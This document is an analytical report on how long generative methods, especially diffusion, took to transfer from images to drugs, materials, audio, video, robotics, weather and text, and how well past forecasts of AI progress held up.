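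Its leading drug is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes its development. One AI system analysed tissue data and scientific literature and ranked a protein called TNIK as the best target. Another generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK's known structure.

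The first rounds produced nanomolar binders, but these broke down quickly in liver preparations, interfered with enzymes that process other drugs, and barely dissolved. Fixing those problems led to rentosertib, which has a $K_D$ of 4.3 nM. The work took about 18 months from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate.

Insilico almost certainly did not use diffusion in the design. Its generator combined dozens of models, including autoencoders, GANs and language models, and the company named its candidate in February 2021. EDM, the first diffusion model to generate whole molecules in three dimensions, appeared 13 months later.

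### AI-designed drugs in trials

The main evidence for rentosertib is a trial of 71 patients in China, reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025). Patients took the drug on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The average change was +98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and −20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

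Those intervals imply a difference of about 119 millilitres, with a range of roughly −11 to 248. The result is promising, but the trial was too small to rule out that the drug has no effect. Side effects were about equally common in all groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare ones. In July 2026 Insilico announced the start of a phase III trial, which will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks.

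Other drugs described as AI-designed have reached trials. The table gives the most recent milestone for each that can be dated with confidence.

| Drug | Condition | How it was designed | Milestone | Role of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung fibrosis | Several older generative models | Phase III began, July 2026 | Almost certainly none |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | Physical simulation and machine learning | Two successful phase III trials, December 2025 | None |
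| Zovegalisib (Relay) | Breast cancer | Physical simulation and machine learning | Phase III began, 2025 | None known |
| GB-0895 (Generate:Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Antibody optimised with machine learning | Phase III began, late 2025 | Not disclosed |
| IAM1363 (Iambic) | Cancers with the HER2 protein | AI predictions and rapid chemistry | Phase I began, 2024 | Possibly, in predicting structures |

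Zasocitinib has the strongest results, but its design relied more on simulating the physics of binding than on generative models. None of the five is known to have been generated by diffusion. This is mostly because work on drugs now in late trials began before diffusion models for molecules existed.

Other drug candidates have failed. DSP-1181, which its developers announced in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter a trial, went no further than phase I. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 failed to reduce symptoms in a phase II trial in 2023.

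### From a binder to an approved drug

After choosing a drug candidate, a company tests it for toxicity in animals and cells. Phase I trials test safety and dosing, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for signs of benefit in patients, and phase III trials test the benefit in more patients. Regulators then review the evidence. The trial figures below come from an analysis by the industry association BIO covering 2011 to 2020, and the discovery time is Insilico's estimate for conventional projects.

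| Stage | Typical time | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | – |
| Toxicity and other preclinical tests | About 1 year | – |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the percentages gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase I is approved. The whole process takes 14 to 15.5 years. If a perfect generator supplied the candidate on the first day, the process would still take 11.5 years, about a fifth to a quarter less.

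Discovering rentosertib, for example, took 18 months, between one and two and a half years less than Insilico's estimate for a conventional project, but more than five years then passed between naming the candidate and starting phase III. A company can speed up the regulatory applications, recruitment and analysis that took up part of that time, but it can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment in the current trial without changing what the trial measures.

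Most drugs that fail in phase II fail because they don't help patients enough. Sometimes the molecule blocks its target as intended, but this has little effect on the disease. Choosing better targets might prevent such failures, which a better molecule generator can't do. Target selection was a separate part of Insilico's work on rentosertib.

### Can better design shorten the process?

Optimists argue that these averages describe drugs designed by older methods. Better molecules could fail less often, which would bring the first approvals forward even if trials took as long as before. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase I and 4 of 10 in phase II. With those rates and the usual ones for later stages, the chance of approval would be 18%, more than double the average.

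The phase I result is encouraging, since safety and absorption are properties a designer can influence. The phase II result is much less informative because it covers only ten drugs. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which includes the usual 29%. The count also included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases.

Developers can sometimes skip the larger phase II trial that often comes before phase III. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company did this in China. Skipping the trial saves time but moves the risk of failure to a more expensive one.

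SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that Baker's group and its colleagues had designed with Rosetta, went from first trials in early 2021 to approval in South Korea in June 2022. The pandemic brought money and urgency, and the phase III trial saved time by comparing antibody levels with those produced by an existing vaccine instead of waiting for people to fall ill. A similar shortcut is possible wherever regulators trust a quick measurement as a substitute for the final outcome, but they have no measurement that reliable for most chronic diseases.

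Better predictions of toxicity could shorten the preclinical stage. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace many animal tests of antibodies with computer models and human tissue grown in laboratories. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025), an early example of what such evidence might look like, reports that designed antibodies caused little immune reaction in samples from human donors. Such tests could rule out bad candidates before a trial, but patients may still react differently.

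Automation has already shortened discovery. Chai's designs went from computer to test results within two weeks, and the Claude agents finished their campaigns in one or two days. Of the agents' 90 designs for the protein RBX1, 28 bound, compared with 9 of 245 from an open human design competition, although the two efforts had different budgets and rules. These gains are large, but they shorten only discovery, and most of the time it takes to get a drug approved comes later. Together, the optimists' arguments make it plausible that some drugs could take well under a decade, but not that a treatment that has to show lasting benefit could take one or two years.

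### One crystal and a dispute about novelty

The laboratory evidence is much thinner for AI-designed materials than for proteins, although materials might be expected to reach use sooner because they don't need clinical trials. When Zeni and colleagues published MatterGen in *Nature* in January 2025, they included one material that collaborators in Shenzhen had made. They had used the model to generate crystals with a target bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. The chosen compound, of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, measured 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the target.

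One success is too few to estimate how often the model's designs work. The real crystal also differed from the design, because tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed at random over positions that the model had kept separate. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was not new, because it matched a disordered crystal that chemists had described in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data. If so, the experiment shows that the model can find a material with a requested property, but not that it can invent one.

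Making a crystal can be as hard as designing it, because the design specifies a structure but not how to make it. Pan and colleagues used a diffusion model, DiffSyn, to suggest synthesis routes, which they followed to make a known type of zeolite with an unusually high ratio of silicon to aluminium. Robots may speed up such work, but identifying the product remains difficult. In 2023 researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making dozens of predicted compounds in 17 days, and other chemists disputed whether any of them were new.

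### Maturity dates for designed molecules

Judged by computer tests, diffusion's success with small molecules would date to 2022, when EDM outperformed other generators on QM9. The dates below instead use laboratory evidence for everything after the first statement.

| Field | First statement | First competitive result | Overtaking | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small protein binders | 2022 | 2023 | 2023, against Rosetta | About 2024 in research; not reached in medicine |
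| Antibodies | 2024 | 2025 | Not established | Not reached |
| Small-molecule drugs | 2022 | Not established | Not reached | Not reached |
| Crystals | 2021 | Not established | Not reached | Not reached |

The date for wide use of protein binders is the least certain because no single event marks the change. By 2024 academic groups and amateurs were entering designs made with RFdiffusion and similar programs in open competitions. The antibody date rests mainly on BoltzGen, because Chai and Nabla have not disclosed enough about their methods. Showing that AI design has overtaken the usual ways of finding antibodies, by immunising animals or screening very large collections, would require a direct comparison. Nabla's designs for two cell receptors bound about as tightly as antibodies found by those methods, or more tightly, but two receptors are too few to settle the question.

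## How long each transfer took, and why the lags differ

Diffusion has not yet produced an approved drug because drugs must first pass clinical trials. That doesn't explain why the method reached speech within three months of the 2020 image model but took more than four years to become competitive on text. Images, text and molecules are too few cases for comparing such lags, but diffusion has also spread to audio, video, robot control and weather forecasting.

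### Audio and video

In September 2020, two teams published diffusion models for speech. Both were vocoders, programs that turn a spectrogram (a chart of a sound's energy at each pitch over time) into a waveform. The best vocoders at the time were autoregressive. WaveNet, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2016, predicts one value of the waveform at a time, so a second of speech sampled 22,050 times takes 22,050 predictions in sequence.

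*DiffWave* (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020) kept the image model's unweighted loss and replaced its U-Net with a convolutional network modelled on WaveNet's. Listeners rated its speech 4.44 out of 5, against 4.43 for WaveNet. *WaveGrad* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a network based on a speech GAN and matched a leading autoregressive vocoder. Both models could run in as few as six steps, so diffusion, which had been slow compared with GANs, was fast compared with WaveNet.

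DiffWave also clearly beat WaveNet at generating speech without a spectrogram, a task on which autoregressive models tend to produce made-up words. In ordinary vocoding it only matched WaveNet's quality, and the best normalising flows were still faster.

Video came 19 months later. *Video Diffusion Models* (Ho, Salimans and colleagues, 2022) kept the image method and made modest changes to the U-Net. Its filters still processed one frame at a time, and new attention layers combined information from the same position in different frames. With those layers switched off, the network could also train on still images, which improved the videos it generated. On short clips of people doing 101 activities, the model had an FID of 295, computed with features from a video network, against 3,431 for the best earlier GAN in the comparison. The clips were only 16 frames long and 64 pixels wide.

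Sora followed in February 2024. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes a diffusion transformer that works on patches of compressed video and can generate a minute of footage. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video", which implies that video generation was at an early stage. ChatGPT subscribers could use the first Sora from December 2024, a reasonable date for wide use, although smaller companies had sold video generators before.

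It is unclear whether diffusion still leads in video. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 comparison of Chinese video models, reports that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had just taken first place on two Arena rankings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers an earlier version, describes the model only as "transformer-based".

### Robot control and weather

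In March 2023 Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy, which generates a robot's movements. It starts with a random sequence of actions and removes the noise, conditioned on camera images. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the program plans again. Many earlier networks predicted a single action by regression. This can fail, as it does in docking, because the average of two good paths around an obstacle may hit the obstacle. On 12 tasks, Diffusion Policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. By 2025 several prominent robot models, including Physical Intelligence's π0, generated actions with diffusion or the closely related flow matching.

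Weather forecasters face a similar problem with averages, because the average of two possible storm tracks may be a track no storm would take. So they run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. In December 2023 Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GenCast, which uses diffusion to generate the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead from the two latest states. Repeating this step 30 times produces a 15-day forecast, and repeating the whole process with new noise produces another member of the ensemble.

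The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is what happened. Lower is better. If a forecast gives 18 and 22 degrees equal chances and the temperature turns out to be 20, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A confident forecast of 22 would score 2. In the version of the study published in 2024, GenCast beat the ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, the leading conventional system, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

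Diffusion soon lost that lead. ECMWF's AI ensemble, which began operating in July 2025, and Google's WeatherNext 2, released that November, both train directly on this kind of score and produce each forecast step in one pass of the network.

### The dates and the lags

The table dates each work by its first public version, except in the protein row, which uses RFdiffusion's journal publication in July 2023. The small-molecule row relies on computer tests because laboratory evidence has not yet established a competitive result.

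| Method and modality | First statement | First competitive result | Overtaking | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, images | March 2015 | June 2020 | May 2021 | August 2022 |
| Diffusion, audio | September 2020 | September 2020 | September 2020, without a spectrogram | Unclear |
| Diffusion, text | February 2021 | February 2025 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Diffusion, small molecules | March 2022 | March 2022 | March 2022 | Not reached |
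| Diffusion, video | April 2022 | April 2022 | April 2022 | December 2024 |
| Diffusion, protein binders | May 2022 | July 2023 | July 2023 | About 2024, in research |
| Diffusion, robot control | May 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 2025, in research |
| Diffusion, weather | April 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 | Not reached |
| Next token, text | June 2017 | June 2017 | June 2017, in translation | November 2022 |
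| Next token, images | January 2016 | January 2021 | March 2025 | March 2025 |

The entry for diffusion on text starts with work by Emiel Hoogeboom and colleagues, because the only discrete data in the 2015 diffusion paper were 20-bit strings. Its competitive result is LLaDA. Next-token prediction for text starts with the transformer and reaches wide use with ChatGPT. For images, the competitive date for next-token prediction is based on picture quality, since the method led on likelihood from the start.

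The next table converts the dates to months. A plus sign means the event had not happened by December 2026. The last column counts from the publication of DDPM in June 2020.

| Method and modality | First statement to competitive | First statement to wide use | DDPM to overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, images | 63 | 89 | 11 |
| Diffusion, audio | 0 | Unclear | 3 |
| Diffusion, text | 48 | 70+ | 78+ |
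| Diffusion, small molecules | 0 | 57+ | 21 |
| Diffusion, video | 0 | 32 | 22 |
| Diffusion, protein binders | 14 | About 25 | 37 |
| Diffusion, robot control | 10 | About 36 | 33 |
| Diffusion, weather | 8 | 44+ | 42 |
| Next token, text | 0 | 65 | – |
| Next token, images | 60 | 110 | – |

The choice of starting date can reverse a comparison. Diffusion took 89 months to go from first paper to wide use for images, nearly three times as long as for video. If both are counted from DDPM, images took 26 months and video took 54. For next-token prediction in text, ChatGPT came more than 11 years after the character-level networks of 2011, 65 months after the transformer and 30 months after GPT-3.

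Lags of zero are also misleading, because they make a field look easy. The first video model was competitive at once because its developers inherited five years of work on images. A short lag in one field may therefore follow a long one in another. The last column overstates the lag, because it includes the time before anyone tried the method in that field. GenCast appeared 42 months after DDPM, but only eight months after the first weather model in the table.

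### Hardware, data and cheap tests

A popular explanation for slow progress is that ideas have to wait for suitable computers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better. Its main example is deep neural networks, which were widely accepted only about three decades after researchers had most of the necessary algorithms. Ordinary processors handled the required matrix multiplications badly, and progress came when researchers repurposed graphics cards designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

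The switch from recurrent networks to transformers for predicting pixels fits this explanation, since graphics cards can process every position in a training sequence at once with a transformer. The delay in image diffusion does not fit, because by the earlier estimate the 2020 model for small images would have trained in days on 2015 graphics cards.

Serving software built to generate one token at a time is a more plausible handicap for text diffusion than chip design. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. The warning seems overstated, since LLaDA is a transformer and Mercury reached its high speeds on standard Nvidia chips.

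Good hardware support can be a result of a method's success as well as a cause. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that the dominant research approach influences which chips manufacturers build. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, according to Hooker, so manufacturers prefer methods that already have customers. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

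Scarce data could explain only some of the lags. Antibody design may have come later than the design of other small proteins because models had few antibody structures to learn from. But diffusion has done worst on text, the most plentiful kind of data in the table, and Kong and colleagues matched WaveNet in speech after training on only about 24 hours of recordings from one speaker. Their task did need less data than generating speech without a spectrogram would, because the spectrogram already contained most of the information about what to say and how to say it.

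Researchers can try many designs quickly when they have a fast way to measure quality. Weather forecasting fits this explanation well, since a program can score a forecast against decades of records in moments. Small-molecule drugs fit it too, because the decisive tests take years. Text again does not fit, since perplexity is quick to compute and hard to fake, but researchers who used it mostly found that their diffusion models were behind.

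An easily computed measure can also make a new method seem to overtake older ones before it has. DiffDock appeared to beat conventional docking programs until Buttenschoen and colleagues checked whether its poses were physically possible.

### Small errors, researchers and demand

EDM outperformed rival methods at generating small molecules in the paper that introduced it, even though one wrong atom can spoil a molecule. This result contradicts the possible explanation that diffusion succeeded with images before text because small errors matter less in images.

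The difference between continuous and discrete data explains the cases better. Atom positions, waveforms, robot movements and air temperatures can all change by small amounts, so each denoising step can correct the one before. Words have no intermediate values, and text is the only field in the diffusion rows where diffusion has not overtaken its rivals on any accepted test. Atom types are a partial exception because they are discrete, but EDM could treat them as continuous numbers.

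This explanation rests on a single failure, though, and diffusion also had an unusually strong competitor in text. Speech had a good autoregressive model too, but WaveNet needed thousands of predictions per second of sound, while a language model can write a sentence in a few dozen. We can't tell from these cases whether diffusion struggled with text because words are discrete or because next-token prediction was already fast and good.

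The number of researchers helps explain how quickly diffusion spread after 2020. Two teams adapted it to speech in the same month, and some researchers worked on it in several fields. William Chan and Mohammad Norouzi worked on WaveGrad, Imagen and the first video diffusion model. Jonathan Ho, who led the work on DDPM, also worked on Imagen, the video model and D3PM for text. But GANs did not succeed on text despite plenty of attention. Researchers also tend to join a field after a good result, so it is hard to tell whether their numbers caused the progress or resulted from it.

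As an explanation for the different lags, commercial demand fits video best. DoNews reports that outside investors put 19.8 billion yuan into Kling, the Chinese company Kuaishou's video business, at a valuation of about $18 billion. Medicine is a counterexample, because demand is very high but no drug designed with a diffusion model has been approved.

Demand may not sustain even a product that works. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026), OpenAI withdrew Sora in spring 2026 because it used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the decision as part of a wider cut to side projects that needed many servers, and notes that xAI and Google continued with video. Those companies found the technology worth its cost, but OpenAI had more profitable uses for its chips.

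### Methods that spread but did not win

All the diffusion rows involve a method that had already succeeded on images. Normalising flows show what the same kind of record can look like for a method that didn't become dominant. Because a flow's function $f$ from data to noise is reversible, it gives an exact probability:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_{\text{noise}}(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

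The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues published an early flow model for images in October 2014, five months before the first diffusion paper. In July 2018 a flow model called Glow generated convincing faces at 256×256 pixels, and three months later WaveGlow applied the design to speech. Flow models for three-dimensional molecules followed in 2021. At the end of 2018 there was good reason to expect more from flows than from diffusion, because flows offered exact likelihoods and one-pass sampling and had transferred quickly to a second modality, while diffusion had not yet produced competitive images.

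But every layer of a flow has to be reversible, and the program must compute the stretching term with little computation. Shirvani attributes the limited use of flows for large images to these restrictions. On molecules, the flow E-NF did far worse than EDM. The idea survives in flow matching, which trains a continuous-time flow without computing the stretching term. Whether flows failed therefore depends on whether Stable Diffusion 3 counts as one of their descendants.

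GANs for text are a clearer failure. A GAN's generator learns from the effects of small changes to its output, but a word can't be changed slightly. In September 2016 Lantao Yu and colleagues presented SeqGAN, which worked around this by using the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning. Other groups published many variants. In 2018 Massimo Caccia and colleagues compared such models with an ordinary next-token model across a range of sampling temperatures, and found that the ordinary model gave a better combination of quality and variety. GANs were the leading method for images at the time, so success in one modality didn't guarantee success in another.

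### Statistical limits

Six explanations, each marked yes or no, can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only ten rows. Many different accounts of the lags will fit so few cases, particularly when the writer already knows the outcomes.

The rows are not independent either. Every diffusion row after the first builds on DDPM, and many share researchers, network designs and chips. If every pair among $n$ cases has a correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information about an average as

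$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With eight diffusion rows and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The true correlation is unknown, but the eight rows clearly count for much less than eight separate experiments.

The choice of dates adds further uncertainty. RFdiffusion first appeared as a preprint in December 2022, and using that date would shorten its lag between DDPM and overtaking from 37 months to 30. Diffusion overtook GANs on images in either November 2020 or May 2021, depending on whether the test is CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Dates for wide use are even less certain, because "use" can mean a consumer product, a research tool or an operational forecast.

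Counting only successes probably causes the largest bias, because it makes transfer look quick. In the seven fields where diffusion overtook its rivals, it did so an average of 24 months after DDPM. Including text, where diffusion has not yet won after 78 months, raises the average to at least 31 months, and this minimum will keep rising until diffusion wins or researchers give up. Many other failures are unknown because researchers rarely publish methods that did not work. Audio, video, robotics and weather are well-known examples because diffusion worked there.

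### A comparison with electric motors

Older technologies took much longer to spread. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David examined why electricity took decades to raise productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a summary of David's argument on the history website HNN. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites David's figures showing that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories at the turn of the century.

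Factories were slow to electrify in large part because of their buildings. A single steam engine drove a whole production line through belts, so owners had stacked their machines on several floors around it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. The main gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines to suit the work. That often required a new building, and few owners wanted to build one while the old one was still usable.

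The lag here also depends on the starting date. Electricity had a visible effect on productivity about 40 years after the first generating stations, but more than half a century after the dynamo of 1866. *Computers, Growth, and Google* uses the 1866 date and places the effect no earlier than the 1920s.

Image generators spread faster partly because people could use them without rebuilding anything. Anyone with a web browser or a gaming computer could try one within minutes. Drug development is closer to the old factories, because molecules designed by a better method still have to pass through laboratories, trials and regulators organised around slower methods. David was also measuring productivity gains, a later stage than any date in the table. Millions of people were using image generators by late 2022, but that doesn't show when, or whether, the technology raised productivity.

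## Forecasts of progress in new domains and how well lags predict it

A table of past lags helps a forecaster only if the next field develops like the earlier ones. One way to check this is to look at past forecasts. Few forecasts about image generation specified both a date and a test, but a bet from June 2022 did.

### A bet on complicated prompts

DALL·E 2 had just come out, and it mixed up details when a prompt combined several objects. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it could put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence, and the two bet $100.

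Alexander was already forecasting from past lags, on a small scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 completed foolishly. Alexander tried nine of them on a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right. The later version also got about four and a half right out of six that Marcus had published as failures of the original GPT-3. Most of these errors had disappeared within a year or two, so Alexander expected a larger but otherwise similar DALL·E 3 to fix the image errors in about the same time.

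The bet's deadline was 1 June 2025. The best image model of that day would make ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had succeeded with a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer holding a red basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge asked his professional raters to judge the images. They accepted only the cat, because the bell looked more like a globe and the basketball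 was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

| Date | Model | Prompts right, out of 5 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

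The later scores come from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. DALL·E 3 came out 16 months after the bet, just as Alexander had expected, but it got only two prompts right. The lag he had taken from language models therefore predicted the product's release date well, but the ability took longer than it implied. Prediction market users made a similar mistake when they gave a 62% chance that Surge would accept a win by the end of 2023. That forecast has a Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the outcome) of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A single miss is weak evidence against them, though, since forecasts of 62% should fail 38% of the time.

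The date of success also depends on the judge. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* called Imagen 3's pictures fairly convincing six months before the deadline, but warned that Chen might not consider the basketball red enough. Thirty-three months passed between Alexander's first claim and the result that Gwern accepted.

### What the bet measured

The terms rewarded occasional success. If a model gets a fraction $p$ of its images right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

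$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

A model that gets only one image in ten right has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries. If all five prompts were equally hard, it would have a 77% chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o was much more reliable than that. All five of its winning pictures came on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition, the skill of building a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, or developers could have made training examples to cover them. Marcus found new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong within minutes. The model failed four times in a row on a prompt for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

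Memorised prompts can't explain all of the improvement. By Marcus's own account, GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL·E 2 and correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Alexander published a prompt with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper headline that GPT-4o did not get quite right. They largely agree about what the model could do in 2025 but disagree about why it still made errors. Marcus attributes the errors to limits inherent in language models. Alexander compares them to the mistakes a person makes when trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and he expects planning to help. Marcus predicted that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, a forecast that can be tested if "easy" is defined first.

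Alexander was partly right about the cause of the improvement. OpenAI built the winning image generator into a better language model, but the generator was not just a larger version of DALL·E 2, because OpenAI also replaced diffusion with next-token prediction.

### Which way forecasters err

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

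| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
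| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The researchers gave their mathematics forecast in December 2024. They expected a wait of about 30 years, and it took 21 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Early in a steady improvement, a score tends to double at regular intervals, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a later one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who sees a gain of two points and expects only two more will make a forecast that is far too low.

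Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicts AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario places 12 months away would take 16 months.

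Not every forecast about AI should move earlier. Most of the abilities in Todd's comparison involve work that a computer can both do and check. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The prediction market on image prompts predicted too early a date. Anyone forecasting progress in drug design has to decide which of these cases drug design resembles.

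Survey questions about generated media are less informative. The 2024 summary of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 researchers, in aggregate, gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Success in either 2024 or 2027 would fit that forecast equally well, so we can't use it to tell whether the researchers expected the milestone too early or too late.

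### An idea from 2020, tested on proteins

In its Image GPT work, OpenAI suggested that the same compute-heavy approach might be reasonable in new fields where experts have little knowledge to build into a model. This suggestion is even harder to score because it included no date or test.

Protein sequences are a natural test of OpenAI's forecast, because nobody can write down the rules that make a sequence functional. Language models transferred to proteins with few changes, but the ESM series of protein language models began a year before Image GPT, so OpenAI was describing a development already under way.

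Adding compute helped less. On most practical protein tasks, medium-sized models have matched or beaten the largest ones. Expert knowledge also proved useful. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures so well partly because its designers gave it aligned sequences of related proteins and built geometry into the network, though AlphaFold 3 later dropped some of that geometry, which lends some support to OpenAI's view. OpenAI's suggestion holds up as advice on where to try next-token prediction and related methods, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that more compute would keep helping.

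### Extrapolating benchmarks and time horizons

A forecaster can also ignore past transfers and extrapolate the trend in the field itself. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, does this for science. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as those at the time of writing. Epoch AI then extrapolates scores on benchmarks that have already begun to improve with scale.

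For biology, Epoch AI predicts on this basis that AI will be able to answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols by 2030. But it thinks that, under current rules, AI is unlikely to have contributed to an approved drug by then, because any drug that regulators approve by 2030 is already in development. In general, it expects physical research to advance proportionally less than digital research.

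Epoch AI's drug forecast may prove too cautious. Epoch AI was right that the drugs of 2030 were already in development, but AI had helped to design some of them. One of these, zasocitinib, has already succeeded in phase III trials, and approval before 2030 is quite possible.

More generally, Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmark trends cannot predict when AI will gain an ability that has not begun to improve. Its example was proving a substantial new theorem without help. AI systems have since proved many such theorems, so the method is better at setting a minimum for expected progress than at predicting the most important advances.

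METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares fields using the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

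If two fields improve at the same rate, a difference in level can be converted into a lag:

$$\text{lag}=D\,\log_2\!\frac{h_1}{h_2},$$

where $D$ is the doubling time and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two horizons. Suppose one field's horizon is 100 times shorter than another's. It needs 6.6 doublings to catch up with the other's present level, which takes 46 months at the seven-month rate and 27 months at the four-month rate. The same gap therefore produces a shorter lag when progress is faster, and lags measured in slower years will be too long.

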